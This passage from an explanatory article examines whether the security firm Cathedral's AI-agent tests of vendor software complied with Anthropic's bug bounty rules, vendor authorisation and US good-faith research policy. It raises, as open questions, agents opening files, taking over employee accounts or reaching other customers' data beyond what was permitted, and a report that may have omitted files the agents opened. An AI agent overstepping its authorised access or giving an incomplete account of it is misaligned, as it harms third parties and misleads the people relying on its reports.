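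Anthropic can change the bounty rules at any time, so the version in force in October may have differed from the one posted in May. A change made after Cathedral submitted its report wouldn't affect that report, because Anthropic judges each report by the rules in force when it arrived.

### What the May rules require

Anthropic tells researchers to do no more than is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a flaw exists. They should avoid opening the data it exposes and should not deliberately read any communications. They may not download or keep data. If they come across data by accident, they must say so in their report.

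These rules require more than Cathedral claims in its defence, because it could have kept its access very small and still have broken them. Suppose an agent gets into a Slack account and sees a list of private channels, which may already prove that it has access. If the agent then opens one message to make sure, it has read very little, but it has done so on purpose, and the rules excuse only accidental reading.

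Researchers also have to provide a working proof, since Anthropic may close theoretical reports without paying. HackerOne, which hosts the bounty programme, asks in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* for clear steps or a working demonstration but no personal information about third parties, so a screenshot of a named employee's salary would be unsuitable evidence. HackerOne also says a programme's policy may override its general guidance, so Cathedral can't rely on common practice where Anthropic's rules are stricter.

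The May rules require reports to include enough detail to reproduce the flaw and an account of any data the researcher accessed by accident, but not a list of everything the researcher tried. If Cathedral left out only some failed attempts, it doesn't seem to have broken these rules. The case that it broke them is much stronger if it left out files that its agents had opened.

The rules don't forbid AI agents, but agents make some of them harder to follow. Anthropic counts tools that generate heavy traffic as disruption, and a large group of agents can easily generate that much. Logging is also difficult, because a complete record of what the agents read would help Cathedral write an honest report but would contain data that Cathedral isn't allowed to keep. Recording file names and times without the contents would solve most of this problem, provided that someone set up the logs that way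 before the test.

Researchers must also leave other people's accounts alone. If the agents got in by taking over an employee's account, they broke that rule even if they opened nothing. Nobody has said publicly whether the agents got in that way.

Another rule requires researchers to add their HackerOne username to every request, which helps Anthropic tell testers from criminals on its own servers. On a vendor's server, the vendor would see the username but might not know what it meant, and Anthropic might never see it.

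Cathedral may also have broken the rule against telling third parties about a flaw without Anthropic's written confirmation. The Post, Stamos and government officials saw the report, but it isn't clear from the retellings who passed it on or whether Anthropic had agreed. If Anthropic hadn't, this breach would be easier to prove than the claim that the report was incomplete, yet Anthropic isn't quoted as complaining about it. Notifying the vendors was probably acceptable, because Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws in other organisations' services.

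### Permission to test a vendor's product

A company that rents software is like a tenant, who can invite someone to test the lock on their own flat but not their neighbours' locks. How much the company can permit depends on where the flaw is.

If the weakness is a mistake in the customer's own settings, like those that exposed some Salesforce customers' records, Anthropic's permission would cover most of what a tester needs to do, because Anthropic controls its own settings and records. But the tester's requests would still go to the vendor's servers, and Anthropic's contract with the vendor might limit testing, for instance by banning automated scans. The tester usually can't see that contract.

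It is harder to authorise a test of a flaw in the code of a service that many customers share. Anthropic can accept a risk to its own records, but not to the records of other customers exposed by the same flaw, or to the vendor's servers, which might fail during the test. Only the vendor can authorise this, and some vendors, including ServiceNow, do so through their own bounty programmes. A researcher can also look for the flaw in a trial account or a private copy of the software, where only their own data is at risk. But using the flaw against Anthropic's account afterwards still means attacking the vendor's live service.

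Cathedral's test probably involved a flaw of this kind, so Anthropic's permission was probably not enough by itself. Cathedral may also have had permission from the vendors, perhaps through their own programmes, but the retellings don't mention any such permission.

Anthropic accepts a similar limit when it looks for flaws itself. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to closed-source software, whose code the maker keeps private, only where Anthropic has obtained authorisation for the research.

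A stolen token can involve three companies. Suppose a tester breaks into a sales vendor's server, finds a token for Anthropic's Slack and uses it to read a message. The vendor would have to permit the break-in. Anthropic could permit someone to read its messages, but the request goes to Slack's servers, and Slack could not distinguish it from ordinary traffic from an approved product. The vendor may also store hundreds of customers' tokens in one place, so the tester could easily pick up one belonging to a company that had not agreed to the test.

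OpenAI deals with a similar problem in its bounty for safety flaws, which requires researchers testing risks from the Model Context Protocol to comply with any third party's terms of service. This makes clear that OpenAI's permission isn't enough, but researchers still have to work out what each company allows.

If a vendor didn't permit the test, Anthropic can't make up for that afterwards. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules in good faith, and it alone decides who has done so. That promise doesn't bind vendors or prosecutors.

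### US policy on good-faith research

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law in the United States, makes it a crime in many circumstances to access computers without authorisation, and it lets some victims sue. In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The department defined this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to make the products concerned or their users safer.

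That definition doesn't require the owner's consent, so a test might qualify even if the vendor never agreed to it. But the department warned that people can't escape charges simply by calling their work research. Its example was someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owners.

The policy is guidance for federal prosecutors, and the department can revise it. It doesn't stop a state from prosecuting under its own law or a vendor from suing. How it would apply to Cathedral depends on facts that aren't public, such as what the agents opened and how carefully they avoided other customers' data.

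Cathedral's commercial interest in the findings wouldn't necessarily count against it under this policy, because results can primarily serve security and also help sell a product. Anthropic's rules are stricter as written. Anthropic presumes good faith if the researcher's "sole purpose" is to find flaws and report them to Anthropic. Taken literally, this would exclude anyone who also hoped for publicity, and probably many professional bounty hunters.

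### When the vendors' names might appear

Researchers who report a flaw privately usually give the vendor a deadline, conventionally 90 days, to fix it before they publish. The deadline discourages the vendor from leaving the flaw unfixed. If Cathedral told the vendors at the same time as Anthropic, between 1 and 26 October, the 90 days will end between 30 December 2026 and 24 January 2027. Cathedral hasn't publicly promised to name anyone then.

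The deadline matters less now that the vendors have confirmed fixes, unless some customers still have to install them. Anthropic's 2026 policy for flaws it finds itself is to wait 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details. Counting from 26 October, that wait would end on 10 December. A vendor's name reveals much less, so there would be a case for publishing it sooner.

Anthropic is about to shorten these periods. It announced the change on 16 November in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) compares the old and new figures.

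| Anthropic's policy for flaws it finds in others' software | Reported before 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of high-severity and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Disclosure of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Turning to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a fix | 45 days | 30 days |
| Disclosure of flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

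None of this binds Cathedral, which found the flaws itself and reported them in October, but Anthropic's reason for the change is relevant. Anthropic says when one AI model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so a reported flaw may no longer stay private for months. If Cathedral's agents could find the vendors' flaws within hours, somebody else's agents may have found them too, perhaps before the fixes.

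Such deadlines are also flexible in practice. In November, Anthropic had still not published some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the people responsible for fixing them another 30 days. January could therefore pass without any names being published. The bounty rules also require Cathedral to get Anthropic's written confirmation before it publishes, however much time has passed, and a vendor with its own programme may have set further conditions.

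This secrecy mostly harms the vendors' other customers. Unless the vendors have warned them privately, they don't know to check for earlier intrusions, and the logs they would need may expire before the vendors' names become public.
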